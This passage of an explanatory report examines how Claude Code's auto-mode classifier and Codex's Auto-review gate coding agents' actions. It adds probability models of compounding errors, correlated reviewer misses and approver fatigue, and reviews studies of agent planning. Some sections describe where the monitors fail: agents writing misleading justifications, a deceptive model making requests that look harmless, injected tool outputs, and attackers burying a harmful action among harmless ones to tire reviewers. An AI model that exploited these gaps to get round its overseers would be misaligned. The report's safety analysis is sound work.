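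Anthropic lets project edits skip the classifier because people can review them later through version control. The classifier checks whether actions are dangerous and authorised, but nothing in auto mode checks whether the code is correct. If a team stops reading diffs because auto mode is on, it loses the review that Anthropic relied on when it exempted those edits.

#### Two stages

Anthropic designed the classifier to run in two stages. In the first, the model outputs a single token, yes or no, for whether to block the action, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the output is no, the action runs at once. If it is yes, the model receives the same material again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage adds little overhead overall. The second stage removes most of the false alarms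 but lets through a few more of the dangerous actions.

For many sessions, Anthropic has since moved this review to its own servers, where it runs as part of requests to the main model. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks it.

#### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except read-only ones. The harness withholds all of the agent's prose and all tool output.

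The classifier isn't shown the agent's explanations because they might mislead it. An agent trying to finish a task could write, for example, that the user had already implicitly approved a deletion, or that the target was certainly its own. The classifier isn't shown tool outputs either, because they could contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those outputs before the agent receives them and adds a warning to any that look like an attempt to take control of the agent.

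The classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or the tool outputs, so if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a real search or made it up. When Anthropic added the messages and outputs, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. It caught the most when it saw only the tool calls, but then it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

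#### Deciding what the user has authorised

The classifier is instructed to judge the real effect of an action and then whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as authorisation. The March version had more than twenty default rules, covering actions such as destroying data, weakening security and running production deployments. An organisation can add its own rules and exceptions and list the servers and services it trusts.

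Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. The classifier finds such limits by rereading the conversation each time, so a limit can disappear when the harness shortens the history, as the warning about the payment code did in the earlier example. Even if that warning had remained, it would not have been enforced, because edits inside the project skip the classifier. A developer who wants the harness to protect the payment files needs a deny rule.

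Permissions apply more narrowly than prohibitions. To lift a block on overwriting a branch's history, the user has to name both the action and the branch, and the permission normally covers only that one action.

#### Subagents and repeated blocks

When the lead agent hands work to a subagent, the classifier checks three points:

1. Before the subagent starts, it reviews the task description. Inside the subagent's own conversation, the lead's instruction takes the place of a user message, so everything in it would look authorised. Only at the handoff can the classifier still compare the task with what the person asked for.
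2. While the subagent works, its actions go through the same order of checks as the lead's.
3. When it finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report, in case something it read along the way had taken control of it. If the classifier finds a problem, the lead still receives the report, with a security warning at the top.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, not a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

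When an agent runs with no user present, nobody can approve its blocked actions. In March, Anthropic ended such runs when they reached the limit. By November, according to its documentation, the blocked action didn't run but the agent carried on. This keeps a few false alarms from ending a long run, but an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions can continue for hours before anyone finds out.

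### Codex's automatic reviewer

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, Auto-review, in April 2026. It is optional, and approval requests go to the user by default, according to documentation from mid-2026. Claude Code sorts actions by type, but Codex sends the reviewer, a separate agent, only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. The reviewer weighs the risk against what the user authorised. It refuses critical-risk requests, and approves high-risk ones only if the user's authorisation is clear enough and no rule forbids them. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

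Trębacz and colleagues argue that the main agent should not make the approval decision because its training and instructions push it to complete the task, so it may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. They also say that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. Anthropic says its own classifier can block a harmful action whatever the model's intentions. These claims are compatible because a gate of this kind can stop a misaligned model, but only when the harm is recognisable in a single action that reaches the gate.

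### Reviewing the pull request

The reviewer of a pull request usually has the diff, the agent's description, and the results of automated tests. OpenAI advises treating Codex's work "like any other PR" by doing targeted checks and reading the diff.

A model can also review the code. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* describes code and security reviews that people can request in a comment or set to run automatically. A pull request marked "reviewed" may therefore have had no human reader. By default, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved. The overnight run that Blahunka described, in which agents reviewed and merged everything, conflicts with that default.

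But an agent's work doesn't have to go through a pull request. In March, auto mode's default rules blocked pushing directly to a project's main branch. By November, they allowed it for the repository the agent is working in. A team that wants a person to review every change has to require review on the server that hosts the repository, where branch protection applies to the agent as it does to anyone else.

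### The login limit at each gate

Suppose the developer again asks for accounts to lock after five failed attempts. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the developer must approve each edit, the test command and the push to GitHub. With Codex's defaults, the agent can edit files without approval. It needs approval to commit the changes, because the `.git` folder is read-only, and to push them, because pushing requires network access. In Claude Code's auto mode, the edits need no approval, the classifier reviews the test command, and the agent can open the pull request without a prompt.

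Now suppose the settings file names the live database, on another server. The agent is making an honest mistake, and in Manual mode the developer can't tell this from the prompt. The classifier has rules against changing production databases, but it receives the request and the command without the contents of the settings file, so it may be unable to detect that this database is live.

Codex's sandbox does better here, without any judgement about the command. With the network off, the command fails because it can't reach the other server, and Codex prompts the developer to approve running it with network access. A developer who expected the tests to run locally might wonder why they need the network. But a developer whose tests always use a remote database would probably have allowed the connection already, and so wouldn't see the prompt.

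None of these gates catches the phone app's unprotected login, because it involves no dangerous action. A reviewer can catch it only in the plan, if the plan lists every way into the application, or in the pull request.

### Interruption and protection

Wang and colleagues describe the choice between gates as a trade-off between user effort and protection. Approving every sensitive action gives strong protection but demands the most attention, and tired users start approving actions without reading them. Setting boundaries in advance takes moderate effort and gives moderate protection until scope creep widens the boundaries. Formal policies can be strict, but few users can write them. Instructions in ordinary language are easy to write but work only if the agent follows them. Wang and colleagues find no type of safeguard that gives strong protection with little effort.

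In April 2026, the 21 products that Wang and colleagues surveyed relied on people. Sixteen let users set boundaries, 15 asked for approval during the work and 14 accepted written policies. None used *intent anchoring*, in which software automatically compares each action with the user's original request. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that human participation is necessary. They also reported that no product had adopted screening by risk.

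That evidence is out of date, and was partly so when it was collected, because Anthropic had already described auto mode in March. OpenAI followed in April, and Claude Code now normally starts with classifier review. Product makers' reliance on human approval was evidently temporary.

Their other arguments have held up better. One is that a request often leaves out information that only the user has, which even a more capable model can't recover. Anthropic's experience supports this. In most of the dangerous actions that its classifier let through, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user's words covered the action. Another is that anyone able to deceive the agent may also be able to deceive the model that guards it. Withholding tool outputs from the classifier removes part of that risk, but OpenAI's testers still found ways to mislead Auto-review.

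Wang and colleagues propose letting low-risk actions through and sending risky ones to a person. The new products also let low-risk actions through, but when the classifier or reviewer refuses an action, the refusal goes to the agent, which looks for another approach. Claude Code notifies the user, who can approve the blocked action afterwards, but the agent keeps working without waiting for an answer. As a result, Codex sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than before, and the user, who knows best what the request was meant to cover, usually has no part in the decision.

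## Theory of accumulating errors and limited attention

Removing people from most approval decisions is reasonable only if agents make few mistakes or something else catches them. It also matters how well people judge the requests they still review. Simple probability models describe each of these factors. Most of the inputs are assumptions, but the models show which quantities matter most, and the arithmetic is easy to check.

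### Compounding over subtasks

Suppose an agent gets each subtask right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets all n subtasks right is then pⁿ.

| Success per subtask (p) | 5 subtasks | 20 subtasks | 100 subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |

The login request had five subtasks, so an agent that gets each subtask right 95% of the time would complete it without error in about three cases out of four. With 20 subtasks, it would do so in about one case out of three. To complete 20 subtasks without error 90% of the time, it would need to get each one right 99.5% of the time.

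The same reasoning works for time. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of tasks that an agent completes half the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's early results fit a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete 80% of 20-minute tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of less than a minute.

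The formula pⁿ assumes that subtasks fail independently, and it can be too pessimistic when they don't. Suppose half of all projects are easy, with a 1% failure rate per subtask, and half are hard, with a 9% rate. The chance of 20 correct subtasks is 82% on the easy projects and 15% on the hard ones, or about 48% overall. The formula gives 36% because it uses the average failure rate of 5%.

This mixture also makes the failure rate seem to fall over time. Of the projects still free of errors after 20 subtasks, 84% are easy ones, so the failure rate on the next subtask is only about 2.3%, although no project has become safer. Ord concluded in February 2026 that agents' failure rates do decline as a task goes on. However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can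 produce the same success rates even if the risk within each task is constant or rising.

Repeated runs of the same task give more information. Zhao found no sign of declining risk in METR's repeated runs, and results for the five strongest models in the first data release pointed to a rising risk. That conclusion rests on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. In the second release, the result also depends on how METR obtained the human working times.

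### Errors that stay in the project

The formula gives the chance of making no errors. After a first error, the outcome depends on whether later work builds on it or repairs it. If the agent stores the lock time in the wrong format, the login function and its tests may both rely on that format. A model's earlier mistakes can also make it less accurate in general. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) inserted wrong answers into a model's history and found that its later accuracy fell.

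An agent can repair its earlier mistakes, so the share of projects it finishes correctly may be higher than pⁿ. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran tests on chains of 20 coding requests in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Compounding the failure rate per request reproduced the share of chains with no mistake at any point, but underestimated the share that were correct at the end.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calculate how much repairing errors could help. In their model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps, and roughly half of those contain an error. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of being repaired at each step, about 60% survive,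 most of them clean.

Repair is now five times as likely as final failure, so only one error in six is fatal. This lowers the risk of a fatal error from 3% to 0.5% per step. A rough estimate of the chance of completing 100 steps without a fatal error is therefore 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%.

These rates are illustrative, and the repair rate is the most doubtful. Wang, Wen and colleagues also had a language model examine the records of 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. The sample excludes runs that recovered, so it can't provide a repair rate, but it suggests that agents often fail to use information they already have.

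A constant repair rate is also unrealistic, because agents fix the obvious errors first. A failing test may be repaired within minutes, while the phone app's unprotected login could stay in the project indefinitely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls the assumption that errors compound independently a useful null model, but argues that real runs tend to either go fine or fail badly. If so, an average failure rate is a poor guide to any particular project.

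### Two checks and a shared misunderstanding

A check has to catch an error before anyone can repair it. Suppose a subtask contains an error with probability e, the agent's self-check misses it with probability a, and a reviewer misses it with probability b. If the two misses are independent, the probability that a subtask contains an error that both checks miss is e × a × b. With e at 10% and both miss rates at 30%, that is 9 subtasks in 1,000.

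Now suppose that the agent and the reviewer sometimes misunderstand a request in the same way. Both might believe, for example, that the web form is the only way to log in. Let 25 of every 100 errors come from shared misunderstandings, which both checks always miss. The other 75 are ordinary slips, of which each check misses one in 15. Each check still misses 30 errors out of 100 when tested alone, so separate tests would give no hint of the problem. The combined result is much worse:

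| | Independent misses | Shared misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 subtasks | 100 | 100 |
| Left after the self-check | 30 | 30 |
| Left after the reviewer | 9 | about 25 |
| Chance that 20 subtasks are all correct at the end | 83% | 60% |

The last row assumes that the agent correctly repairs every error either check catches. With the self-check alone, the chance would be 54%, so the reviewer adds 29 percentage points if the misses are independent but only 6 if the two checks share these misunderstandings. In the corrected formula, b is the reviewer's miss rate on errors *that the self-check has already missed*, which here is 84%, not 30%.

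Coding agents usually write their own tests, so an agent that misreads the request is likely to write code and tests that agree with each other and are both wrong. A human reviewer who starts from the agent's description may pick up the same misunderstanding.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens as the number of checks grows. If two checks each miss a share a of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss an error is:

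```
a² + ρ × a × (1 − a)
```

With both a and ρ at 0.3, this gives 15.3% instead of the 9% expected from independent checks. The difference grows with every further check because the remaining errors are the ones this kind of check misses. In Han's example, half of the answers are wrong before any checks. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, while the independence formula predicts 0.24%. After ten, the figures are 1.8% and 0.0006%. If a type of check never catches some errors, adding more checks of that type can't bring the failure rate below a fixed floor.

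Han uses a single number to represent everything the checks have in common, and these figures assume that no check rejects correct work. When Han drops that assumption, extra checks can eventually make the accepted answers less reliable, because they reject correct answers faster than wrong ones.

#### How often checks share errors

Programmers working separately can make the same mistakes, a problem older than language models. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same missile-defence program without discussing it. They ran every version on a million test cases, and at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of them. Independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight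 line with the first one in the middle. The programs were small, but the students found the same parts of the problem difficult.

Language models share errors too. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that errors are more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Better reviewers may therefore miss fewer errors but have more of their misses in common.

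However, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that when three leading models judged coding agents' work, their mistakes overlapped by only 20.6% on average. This isn't evidence that the models err independently, since verifiers that are rarely wrong would share very few mistakes by chance alone.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a second model improves review, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. However, two reviews by the other model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the other model being a better reviewer. Planted errors are also a mild test because, as Han points out, a check can be good at catching random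 errors and still miss the ones its own model tends to make.

A reviewer from another developer is probably worth having, but a check that uses different information, such as a list of every entry point in the application, may help more.

### Why asking more can catch less

In the escape formula, the reviewer's miss rate b is fixed. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, instead lets it rise with the number of requests the reviewer has already handled. A program gives each action a risk score and asks a person about those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold means more requests. The person's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, is:

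```
reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests beyond capacity), but never below 0.2
```

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The chance of stopping one then falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays there.

A hypothetical session of 100 actions, 20 of them dangerous, shows why there can be a best number of requests. A useful but imperfect program scores the actions. The 25 highest-scoring actions include 12 dangerous ones, and the top 50 include 18. The dangerous actions come up at random points in the session. The expected number of catches is the number of dangerous actions the reviewer sees multiplied by the reviewer's average reliability.

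| Requests | Dangerous actions among them | Average reliability | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 12 | 100% | 12 | 8 |
| 50 | 18 | 87% | about 16 | about 4 |
| 100 | 20 | 56% | about 11 | about 9 |

Going from 25 requests to 50 is worthwhile because the reviewer sees 50% more dangerous actions and loses only 13 points of reliability. The next 50 requests add just two dangerous actions, and the extra load makes the reviewer miss many of the other 18, so asking about everything lets slightly more harm through than asking about 25 actions.

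This result depends on fatigue, on risk scores that are better than chance, and on the order of the requests. If the scores were no better than chance, the second 50 requests would contain as many dangerous actions as the first 50, and even a tired reviewer would catch some of them, so asking more would always catch more. Order matters because a coding agent's requests arrive as the work proceeds. If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, later requests would do no harm.

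#### What Turan measured

Turan wrote 125 agent actions, chosen to include many difficult cases, and labelled 83 of them as needing to be approved or blocked. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a small Claude model scored the rest. Turan then ran the simulated reviewer at every threshold.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when asking about everything |
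|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The risk scores are real measurements, but no person reviewed any requests. For a capacity of 25, the reliability formula alone implies that a reviewer facing 125 requests would let through about 52% of dangerous actions if they were evenly spread, close to the 57% in the table. The harm from asking about everything therefore comes almost entirely from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges.

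The best shares also depend on an unusual set of actions, two thirds of which were dangerous, so each extra request had a good chance of catching a dangerous one. In ordinary coding work nearly all actions are harmless, so the best share would probably be much lower.

It is also not always clear which actions the reviewer should stop. Turan asked a language model to play three different reviewers and label the same actions as each. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. If real developers differ as much, no single threshold will suit them all.

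An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a system that requested approval for about 88% of routine actions let the harmful one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a system that requested approval for about 26%, the reviewer did not tire until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

Several of the assumptions may not hold for real people, who make mistakes even when fresh, recover after breaks, and may notice a command that deletes a whole disk no matter how tired they are. Only experiments with human approvers can show how quickly detection falls over a session.

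### Older research on monitoring automation

Studies of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits support the idea that attention is limited, but they suggest that the number of requests only partly explains why people stop paying attention. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Operators also stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" takes even less thought.

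The half-hour limit applies best to a developer watching an agent's output scroll past. A permission prompt instead interrupts the developer and requires an answer, much like the alarms Bainbridge recommends for rare events. Bainbridge also warns that too many alarms confuse operators, and that someone who has to step in suddenly must decide with little information. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A developer who returns to a prompt after an hour of other work hasn't had that preparation.

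According to Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. They also found that this affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. Developers face this problem when they start an agent so that they can do something else.

This research complicates Turan's advice to ask less often. Fewer requests leave a person less tired, but if the agent is nearly always right, the person may still approve the rare dangerous action out of habit. Habit can also weaken code review. A reviewer who has seen the agent's tests pass a hundred times may read the next diff less carefully, so that b rises as the agent improves.

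Reviewers may also become less able to judge code. Bainbridge observed that operators learn how a plant works by running it and lose that knowledge without practice. She worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand. Similarly, many of the developers who now review agents' code learned to judge code by writing their own.

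## Experiments on planning and subtasks

The formula pⁿ takes the list of subtasks as given, so it can't be used to tell whether writing the list improved the agent's work or whether a different list would have helped more. Several research groups tested this in 2026 by changing or removing the plan while keeping the model, the harness and the tasks the same.

### A plan tool switched on and off

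For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small harness whose parts they could change one at a time. Turning planning on gave the model three things it otherwise lacked: a plan tool much like the one in Codex, instructions to write a plan before acting, and a copy of its current plan on every turn.

The study tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion. The tasks were the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Of the 176 combinations of model, benchmark and harness settings, only eight had planning off, one for each model on each benchmark. The table shows how success rates and average cost per task changed when planning was switched on.

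| Model | SWE-bench success | SWE-bench cost | Terminal-Bench success | Terminal-Bench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0% → 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1% → 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3% → 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

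Only the smallest model solved more tasks with a plan. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified nearly doubled, the only statistically significant change in success among the eight comparisons. On Terminal-Bench, it solved four more tasks. For the two strongest models, planning cut the cost of a SWE-bench task by about 30%. Their success rates fell slightly, but each model attempted each task only once, so chance could explain the difference.

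The plan mainly affected how long runs lasted. The 30B model's median run on SWE-bench lasted 5 turns without a plan and 40 with one, and the share of runs that ended before the model had edited a file fell from 69% to 28%. A weak model can easily stop too soon in a loop that ends when it writes a message without a tool call, for example by describing a fix instead of making it. Seeing a list of unfinished steps on every turn probably makes this less likely.

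The two strongest models, by contrast, nearly always made an edit, with or without a plan, but then kept checking their work. Planning shortened the median run from 108 turns to 74 for Nemotron-3 550B and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, mostly by removing checks after the edit. Fan and colleagues call these checks redundant, and the nearly unchanged success rates support that view. Still, the benchmark's tests cover only what its makers thought to test, so some of the removed checks might have caught mistakes that the tests miss.

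Planning didn't improve the 120B model's accuracy, and it raised the model's cost on one benchmark and lowered it on the other. The share of the model's SWE-bench runs that ended without an edit rose from 16% to 24% with planning, so a plan doesn't always keep a model from stopping early.

Other parts of the harness could matter much more than planning. With the context window limited to 32,000 tokens, shortening the history raised success on SWE-bench by an average of 36 percentage points, mostly because runs no longer failed when the window filled up. At 128,000 tokens, the gain was under 3 points. Fan and colleagues also stored the deleted tool output and gave the model a tool to retrieve it. The tool did not improve accuracy, and in more than half of the settings that included it, no model ever used it.

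### Who writes the plan

A plan can also come from a different model. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran a small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, inside Claude Code and varied only the source of its plan. In the planning stage, a model explored the project and wrote a plan without changing any code. The small model then had up to 100 turns to carry it out. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified were:

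| Source of the plan | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| The small model itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% or 56.0%, depending on settings |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

The small model gained 5.4 percentage points from its own plans and 15 from plans written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the gain entirely to the quality of the plan. But the planner could take up to 500 turns to explore the project first, so its plan could include which function was faulty and why. Sonnet may have done much of the debugging before the small model started. If so, the experiment shows that a weak model benefits when a strong model diagnoses the bug for it, but not that a strong model would do better by writing a plan for itself.

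Time spent exploring may also explain why Qwen3-Coder-30B gained from its own plans but Nemotron-3 120B did not. The two had similar scores without a plan, so model strength can't be the whole explanation. Fan and colleagues asked Nemotron for a plan before it had read any code, whereas Qwen could read the project first. In the login example, an agent that plans before searching the code can't know about the phone app's separate password check, but one that searches first might find it.

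Sonnet's plans worked better than those of Opus, even though Opus is the more capable model overall. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus may have assumed more skill than the small model had. The difference could also be due to chance, since Sonnet beat the better Opus score by only nine tasks out of 500.

The benefit of planning also varied by harness, with the small model's own plans adding only 1.4 points in OpenCode and 1.8 in mini-swe-agent. Additional training helped more. After Thangarajah and colleagues trained the small model on another model's planning stages from 576 successful runs, it solved 53.8% of tasks in Claude Code without writing a plan, and writing one no longer helped. The training had apparently taught it useful working habits that didn't depend on a written plan. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of planning from that of seeing examples from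 successful runs.

### What happens when the plan is incomplete

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Here the plan was a fixed workflow in the prompt, the same for every bug. Its phases were to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduced the bug, fix the code, and validate the fix. The researchers then removed the plan, deleted or added phases, changed their order, or repeated the plan during the run.

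They gave each run three scores between 0 and 1: the share of planned phases that occurred (coverage), the share that first occurred in the right order (order), and how far the agent kept to the planned kinds of work (fidelity). The overall score is:

```
compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)
```

An agent that reads the code, changes it and submits the result skips two of the four phases. It scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or about 0.63 overall.

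All four models fixed fewer bugs without the whole plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which mostly went through the plan's phases anyway. It was largest for DeepSeek-R1, although that model had followed the plan least closely.

Agents generally did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. Without a plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced the bug on their own. When given a plan that left out this step, they did it less consistently and fixed fewer bugs. DeepSeek-R1 also did much worse with incomplete plans, but this is weak evidence about planning because the change in the prompt led it to produce malformed tool calls in hundreds of runs.

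Following a plan could also cause an agent to fail. Without a plan, the four models together fixed 96 bugs that they had failed to fix with the standard plan. Most of these differences were probably due to chance, but 31 remained when Liu and colleagues counted only tasks with stable results across repeated runs. In the cases they inspected, the standard plan had led the agent to write a test to reproduce the bug. The test was wrong, and the agent kept changing the code to try to pass it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct fix.

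For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the plan more closely than failed ones. This is weak evidence that following the plan causes success, because a bug's difficulty can affect both. GPT-5 mini, for example, tended to skip the reproduction test on easy bugs and write one for hard ones, so its failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones.

Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates for all four models. This fits the harness study, where the model saw its plan on every turn, and the finding by Oota and colleagues that agents often departed from a plan given to them only as text. Reminders add little overhead, and they address one likely reason why agents depart from the plan, which is that it becomes a small and distant part of what the model reads as the history grows.

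### Plans for longer projects

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend their own programs over several rounds, so a plan is more likely to go out of date than when an agent fixes a single bug. In one problem, the agent writes a code search tool for Python, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, and later adds more features and languages. The agent sees only the current round's requirements and starts each round with a new conversation and the files it has written so far. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 rounds in total, and hidden tests check each round.

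Three OpenAI models were tested with a plain prompt and with one that required a written plan before any code. The table shows the change from the plain prompt to the plan-first prompt. Its fourth column gives the share of a program's complexity in highly complex functions, where lower is better.

| Model | Rounds passing all tests | Rounds passing core tests | Complexity in highly complex functions | Cost per round |
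|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% → 8.2% | 60.7% → 62.2% | 64% → 55% | $0.66 → $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% → 9.7% | 62.8% → 63.3% | 51% → 39% | $0.72 → $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% → 8.2% | 66.8% → 67.3% | 49% → 29% | $1.51 → $1.61 |

Planning gave the programs a better structure and left their main features about as reliable as before, but fewer rounds passed every test. GPT-5.5's fall from 29 such rounds to 16 may exaggerate the harm, because each round includes the tests from earlier rounds, so one early mistake can make every later round fail. The comparison also favours the plain prompt, because its scores come from each model's best run with it. The results are better evidence that planning didn't improve correctness than that it made it worse.

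Each plan covered only one round, but much of the difficulty came from requirements that the agent had not yet seen. For example, a plan for a Python search tool cannot settle how to add other languages if nobody has mentioned them. The written plan also made every model more expensive to run, unlike the plan tool in the harness study. This may be because a plan written once adds text, while a list that the agent keeps up to date helps it recognise when to stop.

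Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Lolbench*, gave agents much larger tasks, with all the requirements available from the start. They collected 100 written proposals for changes to big open-source systems such as Python and Kubernetes. The proposals average about 5,000 words, and the original developers changed an average of about 5,500 lines in 65 files to implement each one. The researchers tested 28 combinations of model and harness. The best, which used Anthropic's Opus 5, completed 14% of the tasks, and the average was 3.4%.

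To find out why runs failed, the study used fixed rules to detect visible problems, such as missed files, and a language model to judge whether the agent had understood the request and planned properly. When a run had several problems, the study divided the failure among them. On average, misunderstanding the request accounted for about 6% of the failures, and poor planning for slightly less.

Most misunderstandings concerned scope, and almost all planning failures were plans that could not meet the request. These two problems often occur together. For example, an agent may decide that a proposal is too large, then implement only part of it or write placeholder code for the rest. Under the judging model's instructions, this counts as misjudged scope and usually also as a flawed plan, even if the partial version is coherent and well tested. Agents rarely abandoned a sound plan, but an agent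 could follow its plan faithfully and still fail because the plan left out part of what the proposal asked for.

About a third of the failures came from changing some of the necessary files and missing others. But the rule for detecting this compares the agent's changes with those of the original developers. An agent that planned to implement only half the proposal would also miss many of the files they changed, so the classification may understate how often planning was at fault.

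Peng and colleagues then gave three of the agents a file tree and a description of the program interfaces, both taken from the developers' finished solution. Claude Code with Opus 5 rose from 14% to 34%, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol from 3% to 25%, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash from 1% to 17%. The gain for Opus 5 shows that even a strong model can benefit from guidance when the task is large enough. As in the plan-transfer experiment, the most useful information may have been where to make changes. Even with this help, all three agents left most of the tasks unsolved.

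### Dividing the work among several agents

Oota and colleagues compared one form of delegation with three other ways of organising work on SWE-bench Verified. In the delegation approach, a lead agent split the task into smaller goals, handed them to workers and combined their results. The other approaches were following a fixed plan, revising the plan after each step, and trying several plans before choosing the best result. The researchers enforced each approach in code instead of leaving the model to follow written instructions.

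Delegation worked best on this benchmark, although the best approach could differ between models. Enforcing the approach in code, rather than giving an ordinary agent loop its plan as text, raised success from 36% to 44%. When the models could choose an approach for each task, they did worse than if they had always used the single best one. A lead agent's decision to delegate is therefore weak evidence that delegation suits the task.

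This experiment doesn't show that several agents are better than one. Compared with the agent that had its plan as text, the multi-agent system both enforced the structure and divided the work, so either change could account for the improvement. The three models were also fairly small, and delegation might help them mainly by keeping each worker's history short. A stronger model with a larger context window might gain less.

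The other difficulty is that the approaches could use very different amounts of computing, even though they all had the same execution limits. A lead agent and four workers could easily process several times as much text as one agent. If the team solves more tasks, part of the gain may come from the extra computing. A fairer comparison would give the single agent the same amount of computing, for instance by letting it attempt the task several times and then choose among the attempts. The experiments described here include no such comparison on coding tasks.

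### Plans that a person corrects

Products such as Claude Code and Kiro show developers the plan mainly so they can correct it. In these experiments, however, models or the researchers wrote the plans, and no developer who knew the software revised them before the agent started.

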